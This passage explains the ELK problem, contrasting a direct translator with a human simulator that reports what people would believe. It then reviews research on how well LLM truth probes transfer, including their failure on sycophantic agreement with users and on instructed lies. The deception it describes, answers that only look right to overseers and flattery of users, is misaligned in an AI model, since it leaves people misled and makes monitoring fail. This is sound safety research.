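- The *direct translator* works out its answer T(s) from what the predictor represents. If the predictor stores what is at each point in space, the translator finds the diamond and checks whether that point is inside the vault.
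- The *human simulator* works out H(v), the answer that a person would give after seeing the video and the actions.

In training, the translator's answer, T(s), always matches the simulator's, H(v), because people labelled only situations they understood. When a plan fools the camera in a way people can't detect, the translator answers "no" and the simulator answers "yes". If the labels contained any mistakes, training would favor the simulator, because it would reproduce them.

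### Why better labels may not be enough

Christiano and colleagues considered several ways to improve the labels. In one, a person operates the vault, tries to fool the observers, and then writes down what really happened. Suppose the camera has a hundred weaknesses that a person could find. The operator exploits number 9, but an observer thinks only of numbers 12, 17 and 90. A reporter that copied the observer would get the answer wrong, but one that imitated a person who checked all hundred would get it right. Even that reporter would fail if the AI later used a weakness that no person would understand.

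Other AI systems could help people understand more, but training a network may take far fewer resources than anything resembling science to acquire some kinds of knowledge. Human understanding could therefore lag behind the predictor's with any realistic amount of resources. People might instead adopt the predictor's way of describing the world, but the best description for predicting video may contain nothing that corresponds to "diamond", and they would then no longer know how to ask their question.

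Changing the training objective has its own difficulties. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* discusses proposals to reward a reporter if its answers are harder to predict or depend more on the predictor's state, which a pure human simulator would seem to ignore. But a reporter could earn this reward by using the state as a source of random numbers to choose among possibilities that a person would consider consistent with the video. Its answers would then depend on the state without conveying what the state represents.

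These counterexamples are hypothetical. Christiano and colleagues reject a method as soon as they can describe one plausible case in which it fails, because they want methods that still work for systems far more capable than people. They don't show that ordinary training would produce a human simulator, and they say it isn't obvious which reporter training would find.

### How this differs from a reasoning shortcut

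Much like the car's training, the reporter's training leaves its meaning open, because two functions can agree on every labelled case and disagree elsewhere. The car's engineers could distinguish the two with a few photographs of pedestrians, because anyone can recognise a pedestrian. But nobody can write the labels that would separate the translator from the simulator in the cases that matter most, because people would get those cases wrong.

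The two errors also arise in different places. The car's concepts are wrong, whereas the vault's predictor may represent the diamond's position accurately, and the error arises when the reporter turns that representation into an answer. By Armstrong's criterion, the predictor's state tracks the diamond, while the reporter's "yes" tracks what a person would believe about it.

This error is unusually hard to notice because a human simulator gives exactly the answers that its users find convincing. By contrast, a car that explains its stop by a red light that isn't there will puzzle its passengers. Searching for good plans makes the problem worse. A plan that only makes the diamond look safe on camera scores as well as one that protects it, so the search can lead directly to situations where the two reporters disagree.

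### How well truth probes transfer

A probe for truthfulness is a simple kind of reporter. Researchers fit it to a language model's activations on statements people know to be true or false, and hope it will also work on statements nobody has checked. They usually measure success by the AUROC, the chance that the probe scores a randomly chosen true statement higher than a randomly chosen false one. Guessing gives 0.5, a perfect probe gives 1, and a probe that ranks every pair the wrong way round gives 0.

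*Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) reports that, in an early layer of the model, probes trained on simple statements without "not" were almost perfect on similar statements but scored about 0 on the negated versions. A probe that tracked whether "Paris" and "France" belong together would show this reversal, because their belonging together makes "Paris is in France" true and "Paris is not in France" false. In the middle layers, the same training produced probes that handled negation.

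A probe can also pick up superficial cues, such as the length of an answer. Bhandari, M R and colleagues (2026) tried to remove these cues in *Generalizable Probes for Detecting Factual Correctness in LLMs*. They added the word "True" or "False" after each of a model's answers to quiz questions, and trained a small network to detect whether the added word was right. Each answer appears equally often with the right word and the wrong one, so its length and style don't indicate whether the word is right. They trained the network only on TriviaQA questions and tested it on two other question sets. The table gives the AUROC with these balanced labels and then with ordinary ones.

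| Model | TriviaQA | HaluEval (new) | PopQA (new) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.76 / 0.77 | 0.74 / 0.65 | 0.65 / 0.54 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.69 / 0.75 | 0.71 / 0.69 | 0.68 / 0.64 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 0.73 / 0.62 | 0.68 / 0.61 | 0.57 / 0.59 |

The balanced labels helped in five of the six tests on new questions, though Bhandari and colleagues note that the two methods also read the activations at different words, which may explain part of the gain. Even the method with the best score on new questions would rank about one pair in four in the wrong order. The models are small. All three sets consist of short factual questions, so the change of context is mild.

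In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) used a much larger model, Llama 3.3 70B, and more varied data. They trained probes on five kinds of truth, including definitions, facts about fictional worlds and ethical judgements. Each probe scored above 0.95 on its own kind and transferred well to the other four.

The probes then did hardly better than guessing on two kinds of lie, with an AUROC of about 0.55. For the first, the researchers asked the model science and mathematics questions, asked again as a user who claimed expertise and stated an answer, and collected cases in which the model abandoned its original answer to agree with the user. For the second, they told the model to pretend to be a dishonest person making statements about the world, so a true statement broke the instruction and counted as the lie.

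The second set is directly relevant to the human simulator because it separates what is true from what the user expects. Since its labels are reversed, a probe that tracked literal truth should have scored near 0, and one that tracked the user's expectations should have scored near 1. The probe scored about 0.55, which matches neither prediction. Ying and colleagues also trained a probe on this set and tested it on the ordinary statements. It scored about 0.28, so it had partly learned literal truth with the sign reversed.

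The 2025 paper *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* had suggested a pessimistic explanation for failures like these. It found that probes trained on different tasks mostly pointed in very different directions, and that transfer worked only between probes with similar directions. Ying and colleagues reconciled this with the successes by training a single probe on all their data at once. That probe did well on every set, so a general direction does exist, even though training on one kind of data often fails to find it.

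The general direction may still not deserve the name "truth" in the sense used for "Texas" in the Dallas experiment. When Ying and colleagues pushed a smaller model's activations along directions specific to one kind of data, the model usually became slightly more likely to answer correctly. Pushing along the general direction had the opposite effect. The general direction seems to be useful for detecting falsehoods but not to be something the model uses to produce its answers.

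A probe's reading can also go out of date when developers train the model further. In the 70B model before chat training, probes fitted to ordinary truths detected agreement with a mistaken user with an AUROC of 0.74. In the chat version, newly fitted probes reached only 0.62. Ying and colleagues recommend training probes on data that are as varied as possible, and warn that a new kind of deception may still go undetected. Their joint probe detected the model flattering its users because they had anticipated that kind of lie and collected labelled examples of it.
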